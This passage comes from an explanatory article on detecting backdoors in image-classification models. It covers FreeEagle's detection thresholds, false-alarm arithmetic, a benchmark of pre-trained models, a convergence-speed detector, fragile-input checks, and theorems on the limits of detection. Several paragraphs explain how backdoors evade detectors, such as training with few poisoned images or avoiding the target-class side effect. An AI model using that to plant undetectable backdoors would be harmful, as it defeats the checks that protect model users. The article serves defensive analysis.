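These rates depend on having other models, already labelled as clean or backdoored, to set the detection threshold. Fu and colleagues used 30% of their models for this in each combination of dataset, network and backdoor. A site that receives an unfamiliar model has no such collection, and a threshold set using other models may not suit the new one.

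The backdoors were also trained with many poisoned images. When the trigger was meant to work on every class, a fifth of the training images contained it, or 10,000 for CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues used only 75 poisoned images to install a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model. An attacker who poisons so few images may leave a much fainter trace in the later layers.

Even at the reported rates, a detector would raise many false alarms on a large site. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploaded models have backdoors, and the detector finds 75% of them and wrongly flags 4% of the clean models. It would flag 75 backdoored models and 396 clean ones, so 84% of its alarms would be false.

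### A benchmark of more than 30,000 models

Researchers have rarely tested data-free detectors on pre-trained models, the kind that users are most likely to download. Zhao, Du and colleagues did so in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (USENIX Security 2026). Their benchmark contains more than 30,000 models and covers the common backdoor attacks.

Existing data-free methods failed on most of the pre-trained models tested. Zhao and colleagues warn that such methods give users a false sense of security, since a backdoored model that passes appears vetted. They improved the methods, but serious weaknesses remained.

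As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues propose measuring convergence speed, or how quickly an optimisation settles on a solution. They call it a side channel, meaning information that leaks from how a calculation runs rather than from its result. For example, searches on two models might reach equally good solutions, one after 40 steps and the other after 400, and a detector that counts steps could tell the models apart when the solutions alone would not. They used this signal to find the cause of the weaknesses that remained after their first improvements, then built a new data-free detector around it. The new detector outperformed existing ones, but they conclude that the problem is unsolved and that some backdoors still evade detection.

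FreeEagle's design suggests one reason results from one group of models may not apply to another. Its last step assumes that clean models score about 1.0 on colour images. A model trained on different data may have more or fewer pairs of similar classes, and so a different typical score. A clean model could then look suspicious, or a backdoored one could score close to 1.0.

The benchmark is also a reason to be cautious about high detection rates measured on models that a method's designers chose. Researchers continue to propose detectors, such as the one in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), which probes a model's head, meaning its last layers. Suppose a detector did far better than FreeEagle, finding 99% of backdoored models and wrongly flagging only 2% of clean ones. On the site with 100 backdoored models among 10,000, it would flag 99 backdoored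 models and 198 clean ones. Two-thirds of its alarms would still be false, so the site would need a second check before removing anything.

### Difference from a reference and signs of harm

Fragile inputs detect any difference from a reference copy of the model, whatever the difference does. Backdoor detectors work without a reference and look for signs of one kind of harm, so the two methods can disagree about the same model without either being faulty. The table shows this for a verifier who has fragile inputs and the answers that the maker's own copy gave to them.

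| What happened to the model | Fragile inputs | Backdoor detector |
|---|---|---|
| A host fine-tuned it on harmless data | Likely alarm | Should pass |
| A host compressed it to 4 bits | Likely alarm | Should pass |
| An attacker added a backdoor after release | Likely alarm | Possible alarm |
| An attacker poisoned the training data before release | Pass | Possible alarm |
| Nothing, but two of its classes are very similar | Pass | Possible false alarm |

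A backdoor detector can't replace a missing signature, because a model can pass the detector and still differ from the maker's release in other ways. If a host secretly compresses a model, it breaks its promise to the customer, but there is no backdoor trigger for FreeEagle to find. A company that has no signature and relies on a detector to clear its download can still build a fragile test from that copy to catch later changes. The test won't catch a backdoor that the detector missed.

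Better engineering may improve the detectors, but *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, by Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, proves that none can work against every possible attacker without information about the attack, unless the data can take very few different values. Photographs can take far too many, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each. The theorem does not rule out detectors that rely on assumptions about the attacker. FreeEagle, for example, relies on the assumption that a backdoor raises the probability of its target class even without the trigger, which does not hold if the attacker can avoid that side effect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors cannot be found efficiently by testing.
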